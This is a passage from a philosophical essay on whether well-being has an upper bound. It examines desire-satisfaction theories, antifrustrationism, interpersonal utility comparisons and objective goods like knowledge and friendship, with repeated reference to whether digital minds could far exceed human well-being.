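Heathwood's restriction is more promising. It counts only desires for what a person finds genuinely attractive. In a case he takes from Fred Feldman, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She wants not to be eaten by one. If we measure the strength of desires by what people would choose, this is one of her strongest desires that day, and it is satisfied. But her day is no better than if she had never thought about it. Heathwood explains that the possibility is too remote for Lois to feel anything about it, so on his view her desire doesn't count.

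His restriction would also imply that some digital minds can't have well-being. He imagines a being that plays chess to win but has no enthusiasm for winning and doesn't mind losing, much like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He thinks nothing can benefit this being. If he is right, engineers can't produce enormous well-being just by building a machine that pursues its goals with great determination.

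Mariqueo-Russell thinks the restriction excludes too much. People with mild anhedonia (a reduced capacity for interest and pleasure) may feel little excitement about what they want, but some of their desires still seem relevant to how well their lives go. The restriction also doesn't solve the problem that Anna's case raises for proportionalism. If staying in bed doesn't appeal to her, she has no desires that count and her share is again zero divided by zero, and if it does appeal to her, her score is still 1.

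For totalism, the restriction reduces how much well-being some minds have but doesn't set an upper limit. Parfit imagines giving someone an addictive drug and a lifetime's supply of it. Every morning they have a strong desire for the drug and satisfy it at once, and neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful. Parfit thought it implausible that this would benefit the person. Heathwood agrees if they are merely compelled to take the drug. But if they are really drawn to it and to how it makes them feel, and there are no bad side effects, he thinks they do benefit, just as they would from a new hobby they came to love.

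New attractions can make a life better when they are satisfied, and the theory does not limit how many a mind could have or how strong they could be. Some may even be trivially satisfied, as Hemmerich's attraction to Euler's identity was. The fourteen-stars mind would also pass the test if its designers made the existence of fourteen stars appeal to it.

In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett distinguishes desires according to whose sake they are for. For example, a parent can want their child to win an award for the child's sake or for their own. If only desires we have for our own sake contribute to our well-being, the fourteen-stars mind gains nothing from wanting stars to exist for the stars' sake. But a mind could want any number of things for its own sake, so this restriction doesn't bound well-being either.

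A restriction on which desires count would create an upper bound only if it limited their combined strength. It could count only the desires that a mind feels at a given moment, if there is a limit to how much a mind can feel at once. But a larger mind might be able to feel more, as Shulman and Bostrom argued about pleasure. The restriction could instead count just one desire for each mind, an overall desire about how its life goes. On totalism, well-being would then be the strength of that desire multiplied by the degree to which it is satisfied. Since the degree can't exceed 1, each mind's maximum well-being would equal the strength of its overall desire. A bound that was the same for all minds would still require a limit on how strongly any mind could want its life to go well.

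## Antifrustrationism: well-being as the absence of frustrated desires

Totalism puts no upper bound on well-being because every new satisfied desire makes a person better off. Antifrustrationists, by contrast, think that someone who acquires a desire and has it satisfied is exactly as well off as if they had never had it. On their view, only frustrated desires affect well-being, by making a life worse.

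### Kate and the red tree

The name "antifrustrationism" comes from Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*. He assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied. He holds that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is as good as not having the preference at all. This is a claim about worlds, but he would apply it to well-being too. In *Preferences*, the collection containing the paper, Fehige and Wessels (1998) say they believe that morality is essentially about welfare and that welfare is all about preferences.

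In one of Fehige's examples, someone paints a tree red and then makes Kate wish that the tree were red. Kate now has a new satisfied desire, but it is hard to see how this benefits her. Her wish is trivially satisfied in Hemmerich's sense, like Gertrude's desire at 80 to live past 70, and it raises the same problem for totalism. But Fehige draws a general conclusion from it: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

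One odd wish about a tree may not be enough to support antifrustrationism. Suppose Kate had taken up the cello instead and come to love it. Most of us would say that her life had improved. An antifrustrationist can reply that other things are not equal here, because playing the cello also satisfies desires Kate already had, such as desires for enjoyment and company. A totalist will think that she also benefits apart from those desires, because she now loves playing for its own sake. The tree case doesn't help us decide between these views, since we may think satisfying the wish is worthless only because the wish is pointless, or because somebody else gave it to her.

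### From single desires to whole lives

If Fehige's claim is true of all desires, it implies an upper bound on well-being. Suppose Will has sixty desires, nine of them frustrated. He would be better off if those nine were satisfied. If he then lost all sixty desires one at a time, and nothing else changed, each loss would leave him equally well off, because a satisfied desire and no desire are equally good. So Will is worse off than someone with no desires, and satisfying all his desires would only make him as well off as that person. The same argument applies to a mind with any finite number of desires.

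This argument requires only a ranking of lives from better to worse. It does not require measuring the strength of desires or comparing the strength of a human's desires with a digital mind's. It does assume that a human with no desires and a digital mind with no desires are equally well off, but a desire theorist could hardly deny this, because under the theory nothing else could make one of them better off.

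However, the argument requires that a satisfied desire be *exactly as good* as no desire, and Kate's case shows at most that it is no better. Perhaps we can't compare the two. Then it wouldn't follow that a frustrated desire is worse than no desire, and Will might be neither better nor worse off than someone who wants nothing.

In an epigraph to Fehige and Wessels's book, William James claims that the only possible reason why anything ought to exist is that someone actually desires it. If he is right, we have no reason to give Kate her wish unless somebody already wants her to have it. But then we also seem to have no reason to spare her a wish that will be frustrated, unless somebody already wants her to be spared.

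Antifrustrationists can compare desires to promises. Being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it, but you have a reason not to make a promise you would break. If desires are similar, a frustrated desire is worse than no desire, and a satisfied desire is no better than none. The comparison is natural for desires that we deliberately create in others. It is less clear that it applies to well-being, because breaking a promise wrongs somebody and having a frustrated desire does not.

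### The scores

Hemmerich gives a formula for the view, using the same symbols as for the other rules:

W = −Σ D(x)(1 − S(x))

Under antifrustrationism, a person's well-being is the negative of the total strength of their frustrated desires. Bill and Eve, who get everything they want, both score 0, and Will scores −9. The maximum is 0 for every possible mind, and there is no minimum, because a mind could have any number of frustrated desires.

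The formula needs an adjustment if we represent aversions as desires with negative strength. Without it, an aversion of strength 5 to eating blue apples would add 5 to the well-being of anyone who has the aversion and never eats one. This would remove the upper bound, since a mind could have any number of aversions to things that never happen. Hemmerich therefore revises the formula so that an aversion lowers a person's well-being if the thing they are averse to happens, and otherwise has no effect.

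The maximum is very easy to reach. Shulman and Bostrom's red-button mind reaches it as soon as somebody presses the button, and their mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars starts at the maximum. The speaker in another epigraph to *Preferences*, from Samuel Beckett, wants only to sit on his arse, fart and think of Dante, and if he gets to do so, nobody can be better off than he is.

Anna, whose depression has left her wanting only to lie in bed, also scores 0. Frankl's apathetic prisoners would too, if they really had no desires left. Under antifrustrationism, 0 is the best possible score rather than a neutral one.

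Hemmerich argues that it would be hard to avoid Anna's result by changing the formula. Anna has no frustrated desires left to satisfy, and new frustrated desires or aversions wouldn't make her better off. The only other option is to give her new desires and satisfy them. If Fehige is right that this is no improvement, Anna is already at the upper bound that his claim creates.

### How far below the maximum humans are

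Antifrustrationism supports scepticism about vastly better digital lives in one way that proportionalism does not. If no moment of a life can score above 0, a longer life or a larger population can never make the total positive. A longer life can also be worse. Suppose lifetime well-being is the sum of yearly scores, and a human scores −9 a year for 80 years, for a total of −720. A digital mind that scores −0.9 a year for 8,000 years is only a tenth as far from the maximum each year, but its total is −7,200.

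The view gives less support to the claim that flourishing humans are near the maximum at any given moment. We can't use ratios to measure how much better the best life is than Will's, because the best life scores 0, and 0 divided by any negative score is 0. We can only compare differences. Will is 9 below the maximum, while someone with 400 units of frustrated desire is 391 below Will, so Will has little left to gain by comparison.

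But many people whose lives seem to go well are unlike Will. A medical researcher may have a happy marriage and a distinguished career, and also badly want to cure a disease that she will never cure. If that desire has a strength of 300, she is much worse off than Anna. A digital mind that wanted only what it was certain to get would be better off than the researcher by 300 simply because it wanted less, without any new or greater goods in its life.

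### Singer's ledger

We normally take a score of 0 to mark the point above which a life is worth living. Hemmerich points out that if this holds under antifrustrationism, a life full of satisfied desires but with one weak frustrated desire is not worth living. The country vet's life would then not be worth living because of a forged charter she never found out about. Hemmerich reports that Fehige accepts this conclusion.

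Peter Singer tentatively held a similar view in 1993, but tried to avoid this result. He compared desires to entries in a "moral ledger". Creating an unsatisfied desire puts a debit in the ledger, and satisfying the desire merely cancels the debit. Singer then suggested setting a baseline, an amount of frustration at which a life is neutral. In Hemmerich's version of the formula (leaving out aversions), the baseline is a positive number L:

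W = L − Σ D(x)(1 − S(x))

If L is 20, for example, Bill and Eve score 20 and Will scores 11, so all three have lives worth living. The maximum is now 20 and is still the same for every mind.

According to Hemmerich, Singer conceded that the baseline seems ad hoc. If frustration is what makes lives go badly and nothing makes them go well, it is unclear where the 20 units come from. They can't come from satisfied desires, because someone with no desires gets them too.

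The baseline also undermines antifrustrationism's support for the sceptic. If each year of life starts with a credit of 20, the human from the earlier example scores 11 a year and 880 over 80 years. The digital mind scores 19.1 a year and 152,800 over 8,000 years, more than 170 times as much. So antifrustrationism limits the totals for lives and populations only if we also accept that hardly any life is worth living.

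### Whether frustration has to be felt

Another way to make the view less demanding is to count fewer things as bad. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what is bad for people if satisfying their desires is good for them. Many desire theorists have assumed that frustrated desires are bad. Others object that not getting something one wanted would then be bad even if one weren't at all bothered, and say instead that getting what one is averse to is bad.

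An antifrustrationist could accept this objection and count only aversions. The maximum would still be 0, but more people would reach it. If Will would have liked nine more massages but doesn't mind going without them, he would be as well off as Bill and Eve.

Lukas Gloor's tranquilism is a related view about experiences. A tranquilist regards a conscious state as perfect if it involves no craving for anything to change. Someone watching a squirrel in the park may be missing far more intense pleasures, but if they feel no need for them, their state could not be better. Tranquilism therefore puts an upper bound on the value of experience, which ordinary hedonism does not. A digital mind with pleasures beyond the human range would be no better off at that moment than the person in the park.

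Tranquilists and antifrustrationists disagree about the vet. An antifrustrationist thinks her life went worse because she wanted her history to be true and it was false. A tranquilist finds nothing wrong with the evenings she spent contentedly writing it, because she felt no craving. But a tranquilist does think a life goes worse if the person is tormented by fear of a forgery that never happened, even if all their desires about the world come true.

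Teo Ajantaival calls views of this sort, on which well-being consists in the absence of something bad, "minimalist". Minimalists disagree about what the bad thing is but agree that nothing is good enough to offset it. Fehige said that his view may be related to those of the Buddha, the Stoics and Schopenhauer, but that it differs from theirs in important respects.

### Beth's pill

If frustration is all that counts, removing a desire is as good as satisfying it. Hemmerich tests this with Beth, who is in prison and strongly wants to be free. She could probably escape through a secret tunnel without getting caught. A fellow inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom immediately and forever. Apart from that desire, she would have about as much frustration outside prison as inside.

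Suppose the desire has a strength of 50 and the tunnel has a 95% chance of success. The expected loss from this desire is then 2.5 with the tunnel and zero with the pill, so antifrustrationism recommends the pill. Hemmerich finds this absurd. The risk of failure only breaks a tie, because even if the tunnel were certain to work, antifrustrationism would imply that freedom was no better for Beth than ceasing to want it.

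Totalism and differentialism do not have this implication, but proportionalism can, although Hemmerich says that none of the other rules does. If 98% of Beth's other desires (weighted by strength) were satisfied, her score would be 0.98 for certain with the pill and slightly lower on average with a 95% chance of freedom.

Antifrustrationists can point out that pills are a problem for their opponents too. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but raises their lifetime well-being. If new satisfied desires are good for us, taking the pill could be better for this person, even if the idea horrifies them. A totalist has to recommend it whenever the new desires are numerous or strong enough. An antifrustrationist sees no benefit in it for Bill or Eve, who have no frustrated desires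 to lose. But Will has some, so antifrustrationism implies that he should give up everything he cares about in exchange for desires that are certain to be satisfied.

### Death and new lives

Death raises a similar problem. A person who dies painlessly has no desires afterwards, so none are frustrated. If only the desires that someone has at the time count, death can't be bad for anyone and is an improvement for most people.

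To avoid this, an antifrustrationist could count a desire as frustrated if what the person wanted never happens, even if they have stopped wanting it or have died. A mother who wants to see her daughter grow up would have a strong frustrated desire if she died tomorrow. This would also solve the problem of Beth's pill, because Beth wanted to be free and never will be. But it would also mean that a woman of sixty is worse off because she wanted to drive a fire engine when she was six and never did, which is hard to believe.

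Even on this version, death is bad for someone only because of desires they have had. Deleting a digital mind that never cared about its future would not be bad for it, even if it would otherwise have had thousands of years of satisfied desires. If one of its future desires would have been frustrated, deletion would be better for it.

Some of antifrustrationism's implications about creating people are attractive. It fits many people's view that we have no duty to have children merely because they would be happy, but that we should not create a child whose life would be terrible. Fehige wrote that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". Antifrustrationism also avoids what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives.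 It avoids this conclusion because it implies that adding people never makes a world better for their own sake.

Antifrustrationism has the troubling implication that creating people nearly always makes the world worse. Suppose we add up well-being across people. If a million people each get everything they want except for one desire of strength 1, their total is −1,000,000. A thousand people in torment, at −900 each, have a total of only −900,000, so theirs is the better world. An antifrustrationist could avoid this comparison by refusing to add up scores across people, but a world with no people would still contain no frustrated desires, and it is hard to see how any populated world could be better.

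The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* lists Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg and Nils Holtug among the view's most interesting critics. Holtug argues that coming into existence can benefit a person, which an antifrustrationist has to deny. Arrhenius is known for proofs that no way of ranking populations meets every condition in a set that seems plausible. According to Knutsson, most of these proofs assume that making some well-off people even better off can counterbalance someone else's negative well-being. Knutsson disputes that a satisfactory theory has to allow this. An antifrustrationist without a baseline can't allow it, because on that view nobody's well-being is ever positive.

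Antifrustrationists can still say that it would be terrible if humanity died out now. Many people want their children to live and their projects to continue, and extinction would frustrate those desires. Parents can likewise have a child because they want one, and a company can build a digital mind because people want its help. But these reasons depend on what existing people want. If nobody had ever existed, no desires would have been frustrated, and on this view nothing would have been lost.

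## Comparing the strength of desires between different minds

On totalism, a mind with one satisfied desire could be a million times as well off as a contented human, if that desire were strong enough. This assumes that one mind's desire can be a million times as strong as another's. Many economists doubt that we can make even much more modest comparisons. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes Lionel Robbins's claim that there is no way to compare two people's satisfactions. If Robbins is right, it makes no sense to call a digital mind's desires superhumanly strong. One way of comparing people without appealing to strength also gives every mind the same upper bound on well-being.

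### Why preferences have no common unit

A desire has one object, such as a bicycle, while a preference is for one thing over another. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters here. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain that theorists often turn to preferences because they need a way to represent the strength of desires. Someone who wants a good job more than a bicycle prefers having the job and no bicycle to having the bicycle and no job. Strength is then represented by an outcome's place in the person's ranking, and the person's choices among gambles show how far apart the places are.

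Suppose the vet ranks a true history first, a history spoiled by a forgery second, and no history last. She is indifferent between the spoiled history and a gamble with a 60% chance of the true one and a 40% chance of none. We can represent her preferences with utilities of 100, 60 and 0. But if we multiply these by a million and add 7, the new numbers represent her preferences equally well, because they also imply that she is indifferent at 60%. So an engineer who multiplied every utility in a digital mind by a million wouldn't make its preferences any stronger, because the mind would choose exactly as before.

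List counts a comparison between people as meaningful only if it stays true however we rescale their utilities within the permitted limits. If we may stretch and shift each person's utilities separately, we can't say who is better off or who gains more. If we also knew each person's neutral point, we could say that one life is good and another bad, but not which of two good lives is better.

### Hausman's argument for the zero-one rule

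In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that, if well-being is preference satisfaction, there is at most one correct way to compare it between people. On this theory, comparing two people's well-being means comparing how high each person's situation ranks in their own preferences.

A ranking without distances doesn't allow much comparison. Greaves and Lederman describe a proposal on which two people are equally well off if their situations occupy the same numbered place in their rankings. Hausman objected that any count of places is arbitrary. The vet's history in a red cover and the same history in a blue cover could be one outcome or two. If gambles count as outcomes, there are also infinitely many places above and below any place in the middle, so counting can distinguish only the top, the bottom and everything in between.

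Distances help, but only if the ranking has both a top and a bottom. If utility has no upper limit, every outcome is infinitely far from the top. If there is a best outcome B and a worst outcome W, we can express the place of any outcome x as a share of the whole range:

score(x) = (u(x) − u(W)) / (u(B) − u(W))

This is the zero-one rule. Adding a constant to all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the constant cancels out in the subtractions, and a multiplier cancels out in the division. If the vet's three outcomes were the only ones, the spoiled history would score 0.6 whichever set of numbers we used.

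Other philosophers had defended the rule as a fair way to treat people, but Hausman argued that a preference theorist has to accept it whether or not it is fair. At the bottom of a ranking, a person's preferences aren't satisfied at all, so nobody else's can be satisfied less. Someone who thinks that one person's bottom is lower than another's must be measuring something other than preference satisfaction, such as pain.

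Hausman made a similar point about changes in preferences. Suppose the vet and Will each have their best possible outcome, but someone claims that she is better off than he is. Her preferences then change to match his exactly, and she still has everything she prefers. The two must now be equally well off, since they have the same preferences, satisfied to the same degree. So if the claim was true, she must have lost well-being, even though her preferences were fully satisfied throughout.

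If Hausman is right about this, the zero-one rule strongly supports scepticism about vastly better digital lives. No mind can score more than 1, so a digital mind can be at most 1.25 times as well off as a human who scores 0.8. But Hausman thought that the rule gives morally unacceptable results, and concluded that well-being isn't preference satisfaction. A sceptic who relies on the rule therefore has to accept his argument for it but reject his conclusion about well-being.

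### Trouble at the top and bottom of the scale

The range of a person's scale depends on which outcomes we include. Hausman included everything the person has conceived of, not just the options open to them. Suppose the vet's life has a utility of 80, and the best and worst lives she has thought of are at 100 and 0. Her score is 0.8. If she then imagines a far better life, at 400, her score falls to 0.2. If she also imagines being tortured, at −1,600, it rises to 0.84. Neither thought changes how her life is going. Hausman accepted that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, but he blamed the preference theory for this, not his rule for comparing people.

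We could avoid this problem by including every possible outcome, whether or not the person has thought of it. But the vet might then be far below the top. If the worst possible life for her is at 0, her actual life is at 80 and the best is at 80,000, she scores 0.001, and the best life is a thousand times as good as hers. The zero-one rule gives everyone the same maximum, but that doesn't mean flourishing humans are close to it.

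A sceptic might reply that the worst possible life is surely much worse than that. Many people would refuse a gamble with a 1% risk of endless torture and a 99% chance of the best possible life. Anyone who refuses prefers their present life to the gamble, so they score above 0.99. But someone with a dull and lonely life who refused the same gamble would also score above 0.99. They all score this high because the worst possible life is so terrible, not because their own lives are so good.

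The position of a neutral life on the scale therefore matters. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, suggests that the greatest pleasures of all minds capable of pleasure may be equally intense. In reply, a reader describes one person whose worst suffering is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another for whom the ratio is 40. If we give both people the same best and worst points, we can't also give them the same neutral point. Mathers concedes that this probably defeats the simple version of the suggestion.

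The same difficulty arises for preferences. If someone's worst outcome is 20 times as far from neutral as their best, a neutral life scores 20/21, or about 0.95, under the zero-one rule. For a digital mind that can't suffer and whose worst outcome is neutral, a neutral life scores 0 and the best life scores 1. The rule therefore implies that the person's neutral life is nearly as good as the best life this mind could have, which would be very odd.

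Suppose we instead set everyone's neutral point at 0 and keep the distance from worst to best at 1. The person's best life is then about 0.05 above neutral, while the digital mind's best life is 1 above it, 21 times as far. So the factor of 1.25 depends on measuring well-being from the worst possible life. If we measure it from a neutral life, a digital mind could be much better off than a human.

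### Other ways to give everyone an equal say

Weintraub (1996), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. She also attacks his premise that we should reject any theory of well-being that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people. She argues that this premise, if true, also counts against other plausible theories. Hedonism may be one of them, since it is notoriously hard to explain what makes one person's pleasure more intense than another's. If Weintraub is right on both points, the preference theory survives Hausman's attack, but the sceptic can no longer rely on Hausman's argument for a common maximum.

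Other rules also use only the structure of people's preferences. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, start from the same problem as Hausman. We can't tell from two people's utility functions whether Alice's preference for one hot drink over another is twice as great as Bob's preference between beer and vodka. They recommend rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the utilities spread around their average. They claim this is the most plausible way to give everyone an "equal say".

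For example, suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, all with equal weight. Fay likes 50 of them and Gus likes only one, and neither cares about any other differences between outcomes. Under the zero-one rule, each of them gains 1 by getting an outcome they like instead of one they don't. If we instead scale each person's utilities to have a variance of 1, Fay gains 2 and Gus gains about 10. Gus's utility is the same in 99 of the outcomes, so it has to be much higher in the remaining one for his utilities to vary as much as Fay's.

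If there were a million outcomes and Gus liked only one, he would gain about 1,000 from getting it. So normalising by variance doesn't by itself put an upper bound on what a mind can gain. It also makes the result depend on how we count or weight the possible outcomes. Hausman made the same objection to counting places in a ranking.

Perhaps no rule of this kind is clearly right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, says that the group's search for a principled normalisation failed "in a certain sense". It also notes that normalisations generally reward some people for lying about their preferences, and that adding an irrelevant option can change how a normalisation ranks the others. The exceptions either let one person dictate the result or select options that are worse for somebody and better for nobody. The vet's trouble with imagined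 lives may therefore affect other rules as well as the zero-one rule.

Shulman and Bostrom make three objections to equal-say rules in general. One is that a digital thermostat may get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. Under the zero-one rule, moving a thermostat from its least to its most preferred temperature would be a gain of 1, while taking a person from misery to a flourishing life might be a gain of only 0.6. One could reply that thermostats don't have preferences, but the red-button mind raises the same problem if it has a preference.

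They also object that these rules ignore "emotional gloss" and other features we use to judge how strongly people want things. If one person is desperate to see their family and another would quite like to, it seems wrong to ignore the difference merely because both rank seeing family first.

Their remaining complaint is that an equal-say rule gives the powerful no more weight than the weak, so powerful agents with good alternatives may refuse to cooperate. Weighting people by their bargaining power would solve this, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes close to "might makes right". This complaint is about which terms people would accept, and someone can be badly off however much bargaining power they have. The complaints about thermostats and emotion are more relevant to well-being, because they suggest that how well off a mind is depends partly on something other than the structure of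 its preferences.

### Preferences about whose life to have

Another tradition, which goes back to John Harsanyi in 1953, tries to find a common scale in preferences about whose life to have, since these rank one person's situation against another's. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, someone might prefer being Makena and eating meat, with Makena's tastes, to being Laurence and eating fish, with Laurence's tastes.

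Disagreements between people make it hard to compare lives. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Olga and Neil have opposite preferences between the life of a certain academic and that of a certain banker. Suppose both preferences are rational and fully informed, and one life can be better than another only if nobody rationally prefers the other. Then neither life is better, and they aren't equally good either. People could disagree in this way about almost any two lives, so hardly any two lives could be compared.

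If we instead insist that fully rational people would agree, then what it is rational for Olga to prefer depends on everyone else's preferences. The theory then becomes circular, because it explains well-being by rational preferences, which it in turn explains by well-being. The remaining option is to allow a ranking of lives that conflicts with what people prefer for themselves, which gives up the preference theory. Greaves and Lederman conclude that preferences about whose life to have can't provide the missing comparisons.

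### Desires with a strength of their own

In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* (2019), Jacob Barrett argues that people who think well-being depends on our attitudes must use desires rather than preferences to make sense of comparisons between people. A desire can have a strength of its own as well as a place in a ranking.

Greaves and Lederman sketch a similar view, which they call "primitivist". On this view, there are basic facts about how strongly a person wants something and how much they prefer one thing to another, and these facts can be compared between people. Strengths of desire would let us compare how well off people are, and degrees of preference would let us compare their gains. In support, they note that we often say things like "this child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than that one does". But they worry that such claims may really be about preferences. Saying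 that one player wants victory more than another may only mean that the first player's preference for winning over losing is stronger.

If desires have strengths that we can compare, nothing in the idea of strength implies a maximum. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* calls it plausible that the benefit of a satisfied desire is proportional to the desire's strength. For example, the more strongly you want your tulips to survive the winter, the more you benefit if they do. If so, totalism allows one very strong satisfied desire to make a life vastly better than ours. On proportionalism, by contrast, strengthening all of a mind's desires by the same factor would not change its well-being, because the share that is satisfied would stay the same.

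If engineers copied the vet's mind and doubled the strength of every desire in the copy, the copy would make the same choices as she does, because its desires would have the same relative strengths as hers. A preference theorist would say that nothing relevant has changed, while a primitivist would say that the copy wants everything twice as much. But the primitivist would have to explain what has doubled. If it is emotional gloss, the copy should feel more excited when things go well and more upset when they don't. This answer wouldn't apply to a digital mind that has desires but no feelings.

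Burdman (2025) argues that desires can be stronger or weaker in several respects, and that none of these is the primary measure of strength. For example, a digital mind might pursue its goal more persistently than any human but be less upset if it fails. If Burdman is right, there may be no single answer to whether it wants the goal more than a human would.

List suggests that a convention might settle comparisons that the evidence leaves open. Different translations can fit everything that speakers say and do, but long-standing conventions let us choose between them. We could likewise adopt a fixed connection between how strongly people feel and some observable sign of it. List is concerned with felt satisfaction, but a desire theorist could say the same about felt desire. Such a convention is easier to accept for humans, who are built alike, than for digital minds, because engineers could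 give a digital mind every outward sign of longing without giving it any strong desires.

Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little argument that digital minds would or could have stronger preferences than ours. The objection seems fair. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the strengths of preferences are hard to compare and suggest that emotion and psychological complexity may be relevant, but this doesn't show that a mind could have stronger preferences than humans can.

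The reader who raised the problem about neutral points also suggests a method of comparison. Engineers could make a digital copy of a human brain and change it step by step to make its experiences more intense. The same procedure might work for desires, if the copy could compare how much it wanted something before and after each step. The reader doubts that the copy's reports would always be reliable, and also doubts that there is a fact about how much more intense one mind's experience is than another's. If there is no such fact for desires either, a digital mind could want something more strongly than any human does, but there would be no answer to whether its desire was twice or a million times as strong. A totalist needs an answer to say that satisfying the desire would make the digital mind's life vastly better than ours.

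## Whether knowledge, friendship, achievement and virtue have a limit

Objective-list theorists have to say how much knowledge, friendship and other goods a life can contain. Shulman and Bostrom claim that many of these goods are "open to extreme instantiations", so digital minds could have far more of them than we do. Anyone who thinks well-being has an upper bound has to resist this claim for every good on the list, since one unlimited good could be enough to remove the bound, depending on how the goods combine.

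### Qualities with a highest possible degree

Plantinga (1977), in *God, Freedom, and Evil*, distinguishes qualities that have an "intrinsic maximum", a degree that nothing could possibly exceed, from qualities that don't. He uses the distinction to defend Anselm of Canterbury, who in the eleventh century defined God as a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one, and argued that such a being must exist. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Plantinga answers that a greatest possible island makes no more sense than a greatest possible number. The number of palm trees, for example, has no intrinsic maximum, because however many an island has, another could have twice as many.

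Anselm's argument works only if the qualities that make a being great have an intrinsic maximum, unlike the number of palm trees on an island. C. D. Broad raised this difficulty in 1939, pointing out that some magnitudes have an upper limit by their nature (no proper fraction can be greater than 1, for example), but others, such as length and pain, do not. Plantinga thinks that knowledge has an intrinsic maximum, because a being that knew whether each proposition was true could not know any more. He says the same of power, is less certain about moral perfection, and leaves open whether love has a highest degree.

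Some qualities may instead have an ideal amount. In *On behalf of St Anselm*, Danielyan discusses Brian Garrett's reply to Plantinga. Garrett describes the perfect island as one with a series of "ideal" qualities. An island can presumably have too many palm trees, if they leave no room for a beach, and doubling their number would then make it worse.

Plantinga is asking what makes a being great, and greatness may not be good for the being that has it, so these ideas may not carry over directly to well-being. An intrinsic maximum also doesn't guarantee a finite bound on well-being. Suppose there are infinitely many truths, and each one that a person knows adds 1 to their well-being. Knowing all of them is the maximum of knowledge, but there is no finite limit to the well-being a person could reach by knowing more and more truths.

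Broad's example of the fraction suggests that finite bounds appear when we measure a good as a share of something, such as the share of all truths that a person knows, and often disappear when we measure it as an amount. Proportionalism and totalism about desires differ in the same way.

### Knowledge

If we measure knowledge as the share of all truths that someone knows, it has a maximum. But arithmetic alone contains infinitely many truths, so anyone with a finite memory knows a share of zero. The same would be true of a computer the size of a planet, so no mind that anyone could build would be closer to the maximum than we are.

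But most of these truths don't seem to matter. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker counts only "important" knowledge as an element of well-being. His example of unimportant knowledge is the batting averages of a team's middle-ranking players in one month thirty-three years ago. He thinks the basic truths of physics or biology are more important because they cover and explain more.

Thomas Hurka gives a way to measure explanatory knowledge in his half of *Games and the Good*, written with Tasioulas. Each thing a person knows counts for 1, plus 1 for every other known thing below it in a hierarchy of explanations. Suppose someone knows a general principle that explains two narrower principles, each of which explains two particular facts. The four facts are worth 1 each, the two narrower principles 3 each, and the general principle 7, for a total of 17. Someone who knows seven unconnected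 facts, such as the number of grains of sand on each of seven beaches, gets only 7.

On this model, the value of knowledge grows faster than the number of things known. If every principle explains two others and the hierarchy has *k* levels, it contains 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 items and its value is

(*k* − 1)2<sup>*k*</sup> + 1

With three levels, this gives 17. A person whose knowledge had twenty levels would know about a million things and score about 20 million. A digital mind with thirty levels would know about a thousand times as much but have a score over 1,500 times as high.

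Hurka calls his numbers artificial, and some of their results are odd. Someone who memorised 20 million unconnected sums would score about as well as the person with twenty levels of understanding. A totalist about desires has a similar problem with minds that want sums to come out right. Hooker counts only important knowledge, which avoids the result about memorised sums, but anyone who adopts his restriction has to say whether the important truths ever run out.

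Fundamental discoveries might run out in physics, if there is a final theory that explains everything else and has no deeper explanation itself. Mathematics seems to be different. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some truths of arithmetic unprovable. So there is no final list of axioms from which all of mathematics follows.

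Even if explanations never went deeper than three levels, Hurka's total would have no upper bound. A mind that understood a million separate subjects to that depth, at 17 points each, would score 17 million. A limit on depth only stops the total from growing faster than the number of things known. To show that the total is bounded, the sceptic needs either the number of truths that count to be finite, or the value of each new truth to shrink fast enough that the total stays finite.

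One of Hurka's refinements might limit the value of knowledge. He suggests giving a principle extra value for the number of different *kinds* of fact it explains, so that one that explains tides, planets and falling apples is worth more than one that explains only three falling apples. If only new kinds of fact added value, and there were finitely many kinds, the value of knowledge would have a maximum. But Hurka doesn't say that the number of facts stops mattering once variety is counted, and it is hard to say how many kinds there are.

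The most valuable knowledge may instead be self-knowledge. Hooker thinks that knowing important facts about oneself contributes more to well-being than knowing general truths about physics, and that knowing your own failings matters more than knowing other people's. The vet may know herself very well, even though she knows little physics. If self-knowledge were most of what mattered, a wise human might be fairly near the top. A larger mind would have more to know about itself, but it is unclear whether knowing a complicated self is better than knowing a simple one.

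Hooker decides what belongs on the list by comparing two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of a candidate good. We could use the same method to look for saturation. Suppose one mind understands every science that humans have, and another also understands a thousand further sciences of equal interest. It still seems better to be the second mind, if everything else is equal. But we can't tell from the comparison how much better, and our judgements about such minds may be unreliable. So there is no good argument that human knowledge is near a limit, or that a thousand times as much knowledge would be a thousand times as good for anyone.

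### Friendship

Friendship is a better case for the sceptic. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether we should have as many good friends as possible, and compares friends with citizens. He says that ten men can't make a city, and a hundred thousand are no longer a city. The right number of friends also falls within a range, whose upper limit is perhaps the largest number of people one can live with. So he thinks the number of friends has an ideal amount, as Garrett thinks the qualities of an island do.

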